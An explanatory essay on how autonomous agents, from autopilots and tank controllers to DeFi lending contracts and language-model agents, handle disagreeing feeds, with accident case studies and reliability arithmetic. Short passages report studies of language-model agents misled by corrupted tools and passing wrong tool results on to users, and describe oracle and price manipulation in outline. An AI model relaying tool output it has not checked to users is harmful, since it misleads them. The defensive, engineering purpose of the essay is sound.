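# How autonomous agents should act when their sensor or data feeds disagree

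## What it means for feeds to disagree

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without waiting for a person to approve each one. Some agents control physical equipment, such as an autopilot or a controller that opens and shuts valves in a chemical plant. Others exist only as software. A lending program on a blockchain releases a borrower's collateral for sale when the collateral's price falls too far, and a language-model agent (a text-generating model that can run searches, execute code and hand work to other models) answers questions or edits files. All of these agents act on data about things they cannot observe directly. An autopilot, for example, relies on software that computes airspeed from pressure readings.

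A feed is any source of data that an agent acts on, such as a sensor, a price service, a search tool, or another agent's report. Designers often provide several feeds for the same quantity because any one of them can fail. But those feeds can then disagree, sometimes when the agent has only seconds to respond. Waiting is also a choice that can have consequences, since an open valve keeps letting liquid in while the agent waits.

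### Feeds and what agents do with them

While feeds roughly agree, an agent does better to use all of them than to pick one. Engineers call this sensor fusion, or data fusion where the sources are not all sensors. Castanedo (2013), in *A Review of Data Fusion Techniques*, summarises the many definitions as combining several sources to obtain improved information. The simplest method is to take an average. If two gauges each have a standard uncertainty of one unit and their errors are unrelated, their average has an uncertainty of about 0.7 units, because the errors partly cancel. More elaborate methods give better instruments more weight, or combine each reading with a prediction of the quantity's current value. *Multimodal Information Fusion for Control of Rehabilitation Robots in Motor Dysfunction* adds that a robot with redundant sensors can carry on after one of them fails, whereas a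 robot with a single sensor would be paralysed. But averaging works well only when the errors are small and unrelated. A single gauge that is badly wrong can make the average badly wrong too, so a fusion program also needs a rule for handling outliers, such as a vote.

In a blockchain lending program, a single price can determine whether a borrower loses their collateral. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, and a smart contract is a program that it stores and runs. Borrowers are anonymous, so a lending contract cannot check their credit and instead requires collateral in other cryptoassets worth more than the loan. *DeFi lending* (Aramonte, Doerr and colleagues, 2022), a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, puts the typical minimum at 120% to 150%. If the collateral loses enough value, the contract permits liquidation, which means anyone may seize the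 collateral, repay the lender and keep a share of what remains. The contract needs a current price to determine when to allow this, but smart contracts have no access to information outside their own network (*Blockchain Oracle Design Patterns*, 2021). A price oracle is a service that supplies them with market prices. According to *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (2026), an oracle usually collects prices from several exchanges and aggregators, cleans and combines them, posts the result on the blockchain and refreshes it under preset rules. Some contracts instead read the price from an exchange that itself runs on the blockchain.

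Sadeghi and Feinstein (2026), in *Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees*, put the value locked in lending programs at around $80 billion. They give the test that decides a loan's fate, the health factor:

health factor = (liquidation threshold × amount of collateral × price of collateral) ÷ value of borrowed assets

A loan can be liquidated when its health factor falls below 1. A borrower who deposits 10 tokens worth $150 each against a $1,000 debt, with a threshold of 0.8, has a health factor of 1.2, so the loan is sound. If the oracle mistakenly posts a price of $120, the health factor drops to 0.96 and a stranger may seize the borrower's collateral, though they did nothing wrong. If it mistakenly posts $300, the health factor rises to 2.4 and they can borrow more than the tokens are worth and never repay it.

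Language-model agents have a looser collection of feeds. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied three: web search, a sub-agent (a second model that does part of the work) and a code executor. Any of them can return something plausible and wrong, though the researchers point out that most tests of tool use have assumed they don't. The sub-agent returned a five-sentence summary of a document without the document's text. Similarly, a price oracle combines many prices and posts only one. In both cases, the upstream sources may have conflicted badly, and no trace of the conflict reaches the agent.

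### When a difference is a disagreement

Feeds disagree when they differ by more than their normal errors explain. Two good thermometers in one room will rarely match to the last digit, and nobody should stop a process over that. IUPAC's *metrological compatibility of measurement results* (2021), a definition from the international union of chemists, treats two results as compatible when the gap between them is smaller than a chosen multiple of the standard uncertainty of that gap. Kacker, Kessel and Sommer (2010), in *Assessing Differences Between Results Determined According to the Guide to the Expression*, write this as a formula. For two readings x₁ and x₂ with standard uncertainties u₁ and u₂ and unrelated errors, the readings are compatible if

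|x₁ − x₂| ÷ √(u₁² + u₂²) ≤ κ

The conventional value of the threshold κ is two.

The formula assumes that both feeds measure the same thing. Castanedo repeats an older classification in which redundant sources report on the same target, while complementary sources report on different parts of a scene, like two cameras with different fields of view. Only redundant sources can directly contradict each other, although a calculation can sometimes turn a complementary source into a redundant one.

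The same distinction applies to text, but without a numerical test. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes grading instructions that count a conflict as substantive if sources contradict each other on a core fact, give significantly different figures or take opposing positions. A source that only has more detail, different wording or compatible extra facts does not conflict with the others. Someone still has to judge what "significantly" means for a date or a casualty count. Comparison is harder still when the feeds differ in kind. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) tests language models on written summaries, numerical observations and outputs from external tools that support incompatible conclusions, so only their conclusions can be compared.

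### Faults and manipulation

A fault is an unintended error in a feed, as when a gauge drifts, a pipe clogs or a web page goes out of date. Manipulation is a deliberate change to a feed, or to the thing it measures, meant to make the agent act wrongly. Much of the engineering literature defines these terms differently. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) uses "fault" for the cause of any error and lists attacks among the "malicious faults". This makes the catalogue complete, but a designer has good reason to keep faults and manipulation apart. Unlike wear or accidents, manipulation can be tailored to the agent's rules, because a manipulator can study them and then choose which feed to change, when, and by how much. Failure rates from maintenance records are a poor guide to how often that will happen.

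*The oracle problem and the future of DeFi* (Duley, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2023) describes a smart contract that moves cryptocurrency from one person to another depending on the temperature in a certain city on a certain date. One of them could bribe the oracle to report a false temperature or tamper with the thermometer. They could instead warm the air around the thermometer. The reading would then be accurate and an inspection would find no defect, but the contract would still pay the wrong person. The equivalent for a price feed is a trade large enough to move the market briefly, perhaps funded by a flash loan, which needs no collateral because the borrower must repay it within the same blockchain transaction.

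*When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) examines how corrupted tools can mislead language-model agents that investigate cyberattacks by giving them plausible but wrong data. This differs from the threat people tend to think of first, in which text planted in a web page tells the model to do something else. Because the wrong data contains no instructions, a filter that searches for them won't catch it. The agent may also be unable to tell a corrupted tool from a broken one.

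### A tank with three gauges

In a hypothetical example, a controller is filling a tank and should stop at 90% full. The level rises by one percentage point a minute, and the tank overflows at 100%. Three gauges, A, B and C, measure the level, each with a standard uncertainty of one percentage point. They read 71%, 70% and 95%.

A and B are compatible because their difference of 1 point is about 0.7 times its standard uncertainty of √2 points. C differs from A by about 17 times the standard uncertainty and from B by nearly 18 times, far above any sensible threshold, so the gauges disagree. The most obvious explanation is that C has failed, in which case the level is about 70% and about 20 minutes of filling remain.

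Suppose, though, that A and B both measure through the same pipe, which sediment blocked when the tank was 70% full. Both gauges would have stayed near 70% while C followed the real level up to 95%. This is a common cause failure, in which one event makes several supposedly separate feeds wrong. Avizienis and colleagues note that faults with a shared cause generally produce similar errors, whereas independent faults usually produce distinct ones. The agreement between A and B is therefore evidence that they are right only to the extent that they fail independently.

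Gauges can disagree even when none of them is broken. *A Survey on Data Quality for Dependable Monitoring in Wireless Sensor Networks* mentions that all sensors may measure correctly while some respond to a different phenomenon. If C bounces a signal off the surface and the liquid is foaming, C measures the height of the foam while A and B measure the level of the liquid beneath it. IUPAC's definition also covers the possibility that the quantity changed between measurements. If the readings from A and B are 25 minutes old, all three gauges may have been right when they took their readings.

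Leaving foam and stale readings aside, the controller faces four outcomes.

| Controller's action | True level is about 70% | True level is 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps filling, on the readings of A and B | Tank reaches 90% in about 20 minutes | Tank spills in five minutes |
| Closes the valve, on the reading of C | Tank stays about 20 points short | Level holds at 95%, with no spill |

The three readings don't show how bad a spill or a shortage would be. If the tank holds water above a concrete floor, a spill means mopping up, while a shortage may stop a production line. If it holds acid, hardly any shortage would justify risking a spill.

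### Two ways to be wrong

Every design trades off two errors, acting on a bad feed and stopping when a feed is good. Engineers who build fault detectors call these missed detections and false alarms. *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) describes detection as a yes-or-no decision whose threshold must avoid both. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but missed detections more common.

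Adding sensors does not by itself remove the trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms. *Reliability Considerations for the Operation of Large Accelerator User Facilities* (2016), a text on running particle accelerators, illustrates this with two sensors that protect a device. If the device shuts down only when both sensors signal danger, false alarms rarely stop it, but one faulty sensor can leave it unprotected. If either sensor can shut it down, the device is well protected but needless shutdowns are more common. As a made-up example, if each sensor independently misses 1% of real dangers and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe periods, requiring both signals gives 1.99% missed dangers and 0.01% false alarms. Accepting either signal reverses those numbers. A third sensor eases the trade-off if the designer combines the signals well.

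Stopping can also be risky. If a lending program suspends liquidations because a price looks unreliable, the actual value of the collateral may fall below the value of the loans, and the lenders bear the loss. But acting on a bad feed is especially harmful when nobody can undo the action. In the thermometer example, Duley and colleagues imagine a contract that pays out every day for a year based on one day's temperature. Once the false figure is on the blockchain, nobody can correct it, and the payments continue even if the fraud is discovered immediately.

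Language models can trust their tools too much or too little. Yang and colleagues found agents that passed corrupted tool results on to users. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) reports the reverse in mathematical problem-solving, based on an audit of more than 32,000 cases. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong solutions contained a contradiction between the model's reasoning and a tool's output, and in over half of these conflicts the model kept to its own reasoning. How often a model follows its tools is therefore not a measure of good judgement. *MemToC* (2026) makes this point about conflicts between a tool and what a model has memorised, arguing that an evaluator must know which source is correct before deciding whether deference is useful or harmful. Its experiments use tool results that the researchers have made right or wrong in advance.

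### Responses, and the order of work

Halting means stopping the task, or giving up control of it, when feeds disagree. The tank controller would close the valve and call an operator. Conservative action means continuing with smaller, slower or more reversible actions, such as cutting the inflow to a trickle. Cross-checking means seeking more evidence about which feed is right before acting. For example, the controller could use the inflow rate and filling time to calculate how much liquid the tank should contain. According to *A Probabilistic Model For Sensor Validation* (2013), experienced plant operators similarly avoid false shutdowns by comparing a suspicious reading with related variables.

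Of these responses, halting requires a safe state, one in which the system can remain without harm while someone sorts out the problem. A half-full tank with its valve closed is in a safe state, but an aircraft in flight cannot simply stop. Conservative action requires a slower or gentler version of the task. Cross-checking requires time and evidence unaffected by whatever corrupted the feeds.

Control engineers have a standard order for handling faults. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), puts detection first, then isolation (finding which part is at fault), then identification of the fault's size and behaviour over time. NASA uses the sequence of detection, isolation and recovery. The FDITOOLS guide calls isolation significantly more difficult than detection, as with the tank, where it is easy to see that the gauges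 disagree but harder to know which to believe. An agent that may also face manipulation needs a longer sequence, whose first and last steps take place mainly before the agent goes into service.

1. Count the independent feeds. Two gauges on one pipe may amount to a single feed.
2. Decide whether the readings differ by more than normal error.
3. Combine the readings, or conclude that no combination of them deserves trust.
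4. Look for signs that someone has manipulated a feed or the thing it measures.
5. Halt, act conservatively or cross-check, starting from a default that the designers chose in advance.
6. Test the agent on feeds that the tester has deliberately made wrong, and measure its calibration, the match between how much it trusts its feeds and how often they prove right.

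## Checking how many independent feeds there are

Counting the independent feeds comes first because rules for spotting a disagreement or taking a vote depend on the feeds failing separately. The two tank gauges failed together because they shared a blocked pipe. A practical way to count is to ask how many separate things must go wrong before the agent acts on false data. If one fault is enough, the agent effectively has one feed, even if it carries three instruments.

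### Lion Air 610: two sensors, one feed

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. All 189 people on board died, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's notice *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), traces the crash to a sensor that measures angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The aircraft had two such sensors, one on the left and one on the right.

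An engineer had replaced the left sensor the day before. A repair shop had most likely miscalibrated the replacement, which read about 21° higher than the right sensor. Boeing and American investigators later confirmed that the installation test can detect an error of that size. But the engineer did not record the test values, and KNKT could not establish that the test was done properly.

The false reading went to MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, which Boeing had added so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s. MCAS operated only in manual flight with the flaps up. When the angle of attack appeared too high, it tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. A pilot could counter this with the electric trim switches, but MCAS could start again five seconds later. Each of the aircraft's two flight control computers contained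 the software, but only one was in charge on each flight, and it used only the sensor on its own side. The left computer took charge after power-up, and from then on the two alternated. Lion Air 610 was the aircraft's first flight of the day, so MCAS used only the left sensor, although the right one was working.

Boeing had intended the MAX to display a message, AOA DISAGREE, when the two sensors differed. On the older 737-800, the message appears when the gap exceeds 10° for at least ten seconds, according to Aerossurance's *AOA Anomalies on Successive Transavia Boeing 737-800 Flights (F-GZHO)*. The gap on the Lion Air aircraft was twice that. But on the MAX the message worked only if the aircraft had an optional angle-of-attack display, which Lion Air's lacked. Neither Boeing nor the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) noticed this defect before the model entered service. The message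 would have given the pilots, and the engineers who had worked on the aircraft overnight, a reason to suspect the sensor, though it would not have stopped MCAS.

The pilots of Lion Air 610 faced a confusing set of symptoms. The aircraft's computers use angle of attack to correct their airspeed and altitude readings, so the one bad sensor set off a stall warning, an airspeed disagreement and an altitude disagreement as well as MCAS. An agent can also miscount in this direction, by taking one fault for several. The captain of the previous flight, on the same aircraft with the same sensor, knew the sensor had been replaced. He compared both pilots' displays with a standby instrument and concluded that his own was wrong. The remedy was to switch off the electric trim, which his crew did only after 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 activations of MCAS, and which the crew of Lion Air 610 never did.

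Boeing let software with this much power depend on one sensor because of a hazard rating, according to KNKT. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "Major", two grades below "Catastrophic". It assumed, following FAA guidance, that pilots would recognise the movement, start to respond within three seconds and trim the aircraft back each time. The simulator tests behind the rating moved the stabiliser by at most 0.6°, but Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5°. The tests also left out repeated activations, because engineers and test pilots had discussed these and judged them no worse than a single one. Because the rating was only Major, Boeing did not have to do two further analyses that KNKT thinks would have exposed the weakness. One works forward from each possible failure to its effects, and the other works backward from an accident to the combinations of failures that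 could cause it.

The rating also determined how reliable the sensor had to be. KNKT gives the limit for a Major failure as a one-in-100,000 chance, and for a Hazardous failure, the next grade up, as one in 10 million. It estimates that the MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours with two sensors on each aircraft, or about one failure per million sensor-hours. That rate is within the Major limit but ten times the Hazardous limit. It is very rough because it is based on a single failure, but under a Hazardous rating Boeing would generally have needed two sensors.

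Boeing had analysed the case in which one angle-of-attack sensor was lost and the other gave a false reading. It treated the two failures as independent and found the combination improbable enough to satisfy the rules. This calculation was irrelevant to MCAS, because a single false reading was enough to activate it.

Less than five months later, on 10 March 2019, the left sensor of another MAX, Ethiopian Airlines 302, began giving false readings shortly after take-off. MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded that a foreign object, most likely a bird, had broken the sensor's vane (Fear of Landing, *The BEA Weighs In*). Because MCAS used only one sensor at a time, unrelated faults such as a bird strike or a calibration error could start the same sequence. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both sensors.

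### Two frozen sensors and one good one

Extra sensors help only if they fail from different causes. The Airbus A320 family has three angle-of-attack sensors, which its computers use to keep the pilots from stalling the aircraft. In 2008 and 2014, two of an aircraft's three sensors froze at nearly the same angle while the third was right.

The first case was XL Airways Germany 888T, an A320 on a check flight near Perpignan on 27 November 2008, before its return to the airline that owned it. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the BEA's report, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft with high-pressure water three days earlier, probably without masking the sensors properly. Water got inside at least two of them and froze after the aircraft climbed to about 32,000 feet, leaving sensors 1 and 2 stuck at 4.2° and 3.7°. Those angles are normal in cruise, so nothing looked wrong.

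About an hour after take-off, the crew set out to check the stall protections by flying slowly at around 4,000 feet, far below the minimum height for the exercise. The captain pulled the sidestick fully back and waited for the protections to activate, but they could not, because both frozen sensors still showed a cruising angle. Sensor 3 had not frozen, and at 99 knots it set off the stall warning, but it could not trigger the protections. The captain applied full thrust, but the stabiliser had by then moved fully nose-up, and the crew lost control. The aircraft hit the sea 62 seconds after the first warning, killing all seven people on board. The Foundation's account does not make clear whether the flight control computers had formally rejected sensor 3 by then or were simply calculating without it.

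On Lufthansa 1829, an A321 that left Bilbao on 5 November 2014 with 109 people on board, the protections instead acted when they should not have. According to the interim report of Germany's accident investigators, BFU (2015), sensors 1 and 2 froze near 4.5° as the aircraft climbed out of rain into air at −35°C. The angle at which the protections cut in falls as the aircraft flies faster, and when it had dropped to 4.2°, the frozen readings were above it. As soon as the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the computers pushed the nose down, and they kept doing so while the co-pilot pulled back on the stick. The aircraft was losing 4,000 feet a minute when the captain took over and stopped the descent by pulling the stick fully back.

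The A321's computers compared each of the three sensors' readings with the average of all three, and rejected any that strayed too far from it. As long as sensors 1 and 2 passed this test, the computers used only those two in their calculations, and sensor 3 served only as a check. About a minute after the dive began, the computers rejected sensor 3, the only one that was right.

That was bound to happen. Suppose two of the three sensors are stuck at the same value and the true angle moves *d* degrees away from it. The average of the three moves by *d*/3. The good sensor is now 2*d*/3 from the average and each stuck one is only *d*/3 from it, so the good sensor reaches any threshold first.

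The mistake carried over into the troubleshooting. The aircraft's fault display listed sensor 3, and technicians on the ground suggested by text message that the crew switch off the unit that processed its data if necessary. The crew did so, but nothing changed. The technicians did not suspect that sensors 1 and 2 had frozen until they looked at the actual values. About 55 minutes after the dive began, the crew switched off the unit for sensor 2, which deactivated the protections and allowed them to stop holding the stick back. The manufacturer later examined all three sensors with a BFU investigator present and found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain the blockage, though any ice had melted by then.

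Shared causes don't always produce matching errors. In a 2015 incident investigated by the ATSB, blocked drain holes trapped water in an A320's pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. All three systems gave wrong airspeeds at various times during take-off and climb. The crew did not notice, but the aircraft's computers detected the errors, disconnected the autopilot and generated a disagreement alert. Matching errors in just two sensors would have been harder to detect, and in that respect more dangerous.

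### Buncefield: a backup that was already dead

Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, had two means of tracking its level. COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official British report, describes a gauge that staff used to follow the filling and an independent high-level switch meant to stop it automatically. On the evening of 10 December 2005 the tank began to take in petrol at 550 cubic metres an hour. From about 3am the gauge reading stayed flat, according to Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006), although the petrol kept coming. By 5.20am, when the tank should have been full, nearly 1,300 cubic metres had gone in without moving the gauge. The switch did not stop the filling. IFSEC Global's *Poor maintenance and safety management caused Buncefield fire, report finds* describes petrol spilling from vents in the tank's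 roof before 6am. The vapour exploded, causing more than $1.6 billion in damage.

The two instruments failed for different reasons. The gauge had stuck repeatedly since its servicing that August, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Buncefield Report Faults PSM Failures* (2011). The switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, but nobody had fitted one because nobody at the depot knew what it was for. Poor upkeep connected the two failures, but no single event disabled both instruments, so Buncefield was not a common cause failure in the strict sense. Because the switch was already out of action, the gauge was the tank's only working feed, and the tank had no working feed once the gauge stuck.

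A broken switch of this kind is hard to notice because a working one is also silent unless the level is dangerously high. That night the silence would have seemed to confirm the gauge. Regular testing limits how long such a failure can stay hidden. Suppose a switch breaks on average once in 50 years and only a test can reveal the failure. With a test every year, a failure stays hidden for half a year on average, so the switch is out of action about 1% of the time. If nobody tests it for ten years, the chance that it is broken by then is about 18%. Some sites had no way to test their switches. According to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, staff could not check Tank 912's original switch, a type from the early 1980s.

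The gauging system could also compare a tank's expected change in level with its actual change and raise an alarm if they differed. This was the natural way to detect a gauge that had stuck while the tank was filling, but the investigation's data suggest that staff had not set the function up correctly for Tank 912.

### What a shared cause does to the odds

Suppose an agent has three feeds and acts on whatever at least two of them report. Each feed has a 0.01 probability of being wrong at any moment. If they fail independently, the probability that two or more are wrong together is

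3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The first term covers the three ways exactly two feeds can be wrong, and the second covers all three being wrong. Now suppose a tenth of each feed's failures come from a shared cause that makes all three wrong at once. This cause has a probability of 0.001. Each feed also fails separately with a probability of 0.009, and two or more of these separate failures coincide with a probability of about 0.00024. The total is about 0.0012, four times the earlier figure, and the shared cause accounts for four-fifths of it.

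Some variations show which improvements are worth paying for.

| Arrangement | Probability of a wrong majority, no shared cause | Same, with a tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| Three feeds, each wrong 1% of the time | 0.0003 | 0.0012 |
| Five feeds, each wrong 1% of the time | 0.00001 | 0.0010 |
| Three feeds, each wrong 0.1% of the time | 0.000003 | 0.0001 |

Going from three feeds to five cuts the risk of a wrong majority by a factor of 30 if the feeds are independent, but by less than a fifth if a tenth of their failures are shared. In the second case, adding similar feeds can't bring the risk below 0.001, the probability of the shared cause. Separating the feeds reduces the risk more than adding similar ones. If moving the gauges onto different pipes cut the shared fraction from a tenth to a fiftieth, three feeds would have a wrong majority about 0.0005 of the time, half the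 figure for five feeds that share a tenth of their failures.

Safety engineers call this fraction the beta factor, written β. It is the share of a feed's failures that have a common cause:

β = rate of common cause failures ÷ rate of all failures

For three feeds that each fail with probability *p*, the chance of a wrong majority is roughly β*p* + 3(1 − β)²*p*². When *p* is small, the second term shrinks much faster than the first, so the more reliable the individual feeds are, the more β matters.

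One way to estimate β is from failure records. Imagine a company with many tanks, each with two gauges. Its records show 90 occasions when one gauge failed alone and 5 when a single cause disabled both. That makes 100 gauge failures, of which 10 were shared, so β is 0.1. But this estimate rests on only five shared events, and chance could easily produce that number if the true β were anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.2. Somebody also has to decide what counts as shared. For example, if the same corrosive vapour destroys one gauge in March and the other in April, that could be counted as one event or two.

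The other way is a checklist. Under IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, engineers score a design on factors such as the physical separation of its channels, the variety of its equipment, its maintenance procedures and its exposure to heat or damp. The score gives a β between 1% and 10% for sensors, before adjusting for the number of channels. The scores rest on judgement, but engineers have to examine each possible link between feeds to assign them, and the method works for new designs with no failure records.

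The simple beta model assumes that a shared cause disables every feed. On each of the two Airbuses, ice disabled two of the three feeds, which was worse in one respect because those two outvoted the third. More detailed models, such as the alpha-factor model, give separate probabilities for a cause that disables two feeds and one that disables three, but they need even more data. A β estimated from maintenance records also doesn't account for manipulation. Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency trading platform, took a price from three exchanges, and one trader pushed the price up on all three.

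### Questions that expose shared causes

The number of independent feeds depends on what might go wrong. Three sensors spread around an aircraft's nose may well be three independent feeds in a bird strike, but they may be only one if water and cold can affect them all together. So the designers have to go through the possible causes of failure and work out which feeds each could affect.

- Who made the parts? All three sensors on the Lufthansa aircraft had the same part number, so a weakness in one was a weakness in all. An FAA rule, available from the US Department of Transportation, later required airlines to replace certain angle-of-attack sensors across the A320 family. Buying from two suppliers reduces this risk, provided that the second supplier doesn't use the same component inside.

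- What do the feeds physically share? The obvious candidates are power supplies, cables, pipes and mountings. Each angle-of-attack sensor on the 737 MAX contains two resolvers, devices that turn the vane's position into an electrical signal. They look like a pair of independent readings, but they sit on one vane, and KNKT found that a single wrong switch setting during calibration could bias both.

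- Do they run the same software? Identical programs make identical mistakes when they receive identical inputs. The same goes for a language-model agent that asks a second copy of its own model to check a sub-agent's work. The copy may catch a random slip, but it is likely to share any misconception that comes from training.

- Who maintains them, and when? One badly done rinse disabled two sensors on the XL Airways aircraft. If different people service the feeds on different days, a single mistake is less likely to reach all of them, and the feeds not yet serviced can reveal it. This costs more, and it does nothing about a mistake in the manual.

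- When did each feed last prove that it works? At Buncefield the honest answer for the high-level switch would have shown that the tank had no backup. For software, the equivalent is to feed in a value that should trigger an alarm and see whether it does.

- Where do the data come from originally? During the Lion Air flight the first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed, hoping for a second opinion. But the controller's radar display took its altitude from the aircraft's own transmissions, so for altitude at least the answer could add nothing. Two price oracles have the same defect if both take their prices from one exchange.

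It is especially hard for a language-model agent to tell how many independent feeds it has. Suppose it finds the same casualty figure through a web search, in a sub-agent's summary and on a news site. All three may come from one press release, even if the tools, publishers and wording differ, in which case the agent has only one feed. The agent can trace each claim to the earliest source cited and count those sources instead of the pages. Where pages cite nothing, shared mistakes are the best clue. Two pages can independently give the correct date of an event, but if both misspell a witness's name in the same way, one probably copied the other, or both copied a third. If the agent cannot trace a claim, it is safer to count all the untraced pages as one feed.

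## Deciding when a difference counts as a disagreement

The compatibility formula for two gauges handles a single comparison, but a deployed agent makes thousands an hour, and some faults, such as a gauge that has stopped updating, may not produce a difference at first. Designers therefore combine tests of whether a reading is possible, how old it is, whether it matches the other feeds, whether it matches a prediction, and how long any mismatch lasts.

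### Impossible and outdated readings

A plausibility limit rejects readings that cannot be true. The tank's level cannot be −5% or 130%, and because it rises by one percentage point a minute, it cannot jump from 70% to 95% in a second. This test needs only one feed, and it works even when every feed has the same error, if that error is large enough. It cannot catch a gauge stuck at 70%, because 70% is a normal level.

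On 15 February 2026, the lending program Moonwell began valuing the token cbETH at about $1.12, when its market price was about $2,200. cbETH represents ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) that the exchange Coinbase holds for customers, plus the rewards that ether has earned. Catenaa's *Moonwell Oracle Error Triggers $1.8M Bad Debt* (2026) traces the error to a configuration change that made Moonwell's price oracle use the price of cbETH in ether without multiplying it by the price of ether in dollars. The figure of 1.12 fits this explanation, because the accumulated rewards make one cbETH worth slightly more than one ether.

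Borrowers' collateral now looked almost worthless, so bots could repay small debts and seize large amounts of it. They took about 1,096 cbETH, worth some $2.4 million at the market price, and left Moonwell with $1.78 million in loans that had no collateral behind them. Reports agree on the false price and the loss but differ on Moonwell's record. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* counts two misconfigurations in four months, while Rekt's *Moonwell* (2026) counts three oracle failures and criticizes Moonwell for skipping the sanity check.

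Almost any limit would have caught a fall of 99.95%, but choosing one that catches less obvious errors is harder. A cryptoasset can lose a third of its value in a day, and a rule that rejected every fall of more than 20% would block liquidations during a crash, when lenders need them. For cbETH, a limit relative to the price of ether works better. The program could reject any price below, say, half that of ether, which would not block liquidations if both fell together.

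An age limit rejects readings that are too old to use. A designer can set it by dividing the error the agent can tolerate by the fastest rate at which the quantity changes. If the tank controller can tolerate half a point of error from delay, a reading should be no more than 30 seconds old. The age must be counted from the time of measurement, because a web page fetched a second ago may contain last year's figure. A stuck gauge can also keep reporting the same value with new timestamps. Signs that may reveal this include a lack of normal jitter or a flat reading while liquid is flowing in, as at Buncefield.

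### Comparing a reading with other feeds and with a prediction

An agent with three feeds can compare each reading with the median, which one extreme reading cannot shift far. The limit on how far a reading may differ from the median has to allow for harmless differences. The Airbus A330, for example, has one angle-of-attack sensor on the left of its nose and two close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways through the air, the two sides can give significantly different readings, according to the ATSB. With a limit suited to steady flight, an agent could therefore reject a working sensor during a sideslip. Comparing feeds also won't detect frozen sensors that agree.

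A prediction from other information can expose errors that the feeds share. The agent subtracts the prediction from the reading and divides by the normal size of that difference. The result is the normalised residual:

r = (reading − prediction) ÷ expected standard deviation of the difference

The expected standard deviation covers the uncertainty of both the reading and the prediction. A residual of 1 standard deviation is common, 3 in either direction is unusual, and 10 is practically impossible without a fault in the feed or the prediction.

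In the tank example, gauges A, B and C read 71%, 70% and 95%. Suppose staff measured the level by hand at 50%, with a standard uncertainty of one point, and the tank has been filling since then at 1 point a minute, give or take 0.05. If 20 minutes have passed, the predicted level is 70%. The hand measurement, the inflow and the gauge each contribute one point of uncertainty, for a combined uncertainty of √3, or about 1.7 points. If 45 minutes have passed, the predicted level is 95%. The inflow now contributes 2.25 points, and the combined uncertainty is about 2.7 points.

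| Time since the hand measurement | Predicted level | Residual of A | Residual of B | Residual of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 70% | 0.6 | 0.0 | 14.4 |
| 45 minutes | 95% | −9.0 | −9.4 | 0.0 |

The same readings point to a fault in C after 20 minutes, but to faults in both A and B after 45 minutes. An agent could not tell these cases apart just by comparing the gauges with one another.

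The prediction becomes less certain over time, so the limit has to widen. If the controller divided the difference by the gauge's uncertainty of one point alone, a good gauge would have a residual beyond 3 about a quarter of the time after 45 minutes. The prediction can also be wrong. If the tank is leaking, all three gauges may be right and the prediction too high.

### The cost of a tight limit

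The common three-sigma test raises an alarm when the residual is beyond 3 in either direction. If errors follow the usual bell curve, a working gauge fails this test 0.27% of the time. But a gauge that reports ten times a second gives 36,000 readings an hour, so it would raise about 97 false alarms in that hour. The table shows the effect of looser limits. Its last column assumes an error four times the standard deviation.

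| Limit on the residual | False alarms from a working gauge | Chance of catching the error in one reading |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97 an hour | 84% |
| 4 | About 2 an hour | 50% |
| 5 | One every two days | 16% |

Real errors often include more extreme values than a bell curve would produce, so a designer should check these rates against recordings from working gauges.

A persistence test, which raises an alarm only if the mismatch lasts, offers a better trade-off. If the controller waits for three consecutive readings beyond 3, and the errors in successive readings are unrelated, false alarms fall from 97 an hour to about one every two months, with only a fifth of a second of extra delay. But successive errors are often related. For example, a wave in the tank that lasts half a second affects five readings in a row. The required duration must therefore be longer than ordinary disturbances but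 short enough to leave time to act.

### Qantas 72: spikes 1.2 seconds apart

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, twice pitched nose-down because of a gap in this kind of test. Its three air data units each processed readings from their own sensors and sent the results to the flight control computers. According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), unit 1 began sending brief spikes of wrong values while the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet. It was probably attaching the label of one measurement to the value of another. Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine* identifies the measurements as altitude and angle of attack. The other two units worked normally throughout.

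Each unit could flag its own data as invalid. Unit 1 did so for almost all its faulty data on the aircraft's attitude and motion, but it sent most of its air data, including the spikes in angle of attack, as valid. The flight control computers therefore had to detect those spikes themselves. They compared the angles of attack from the three units 25 times a second. If one differed too much from the median for more than a second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.

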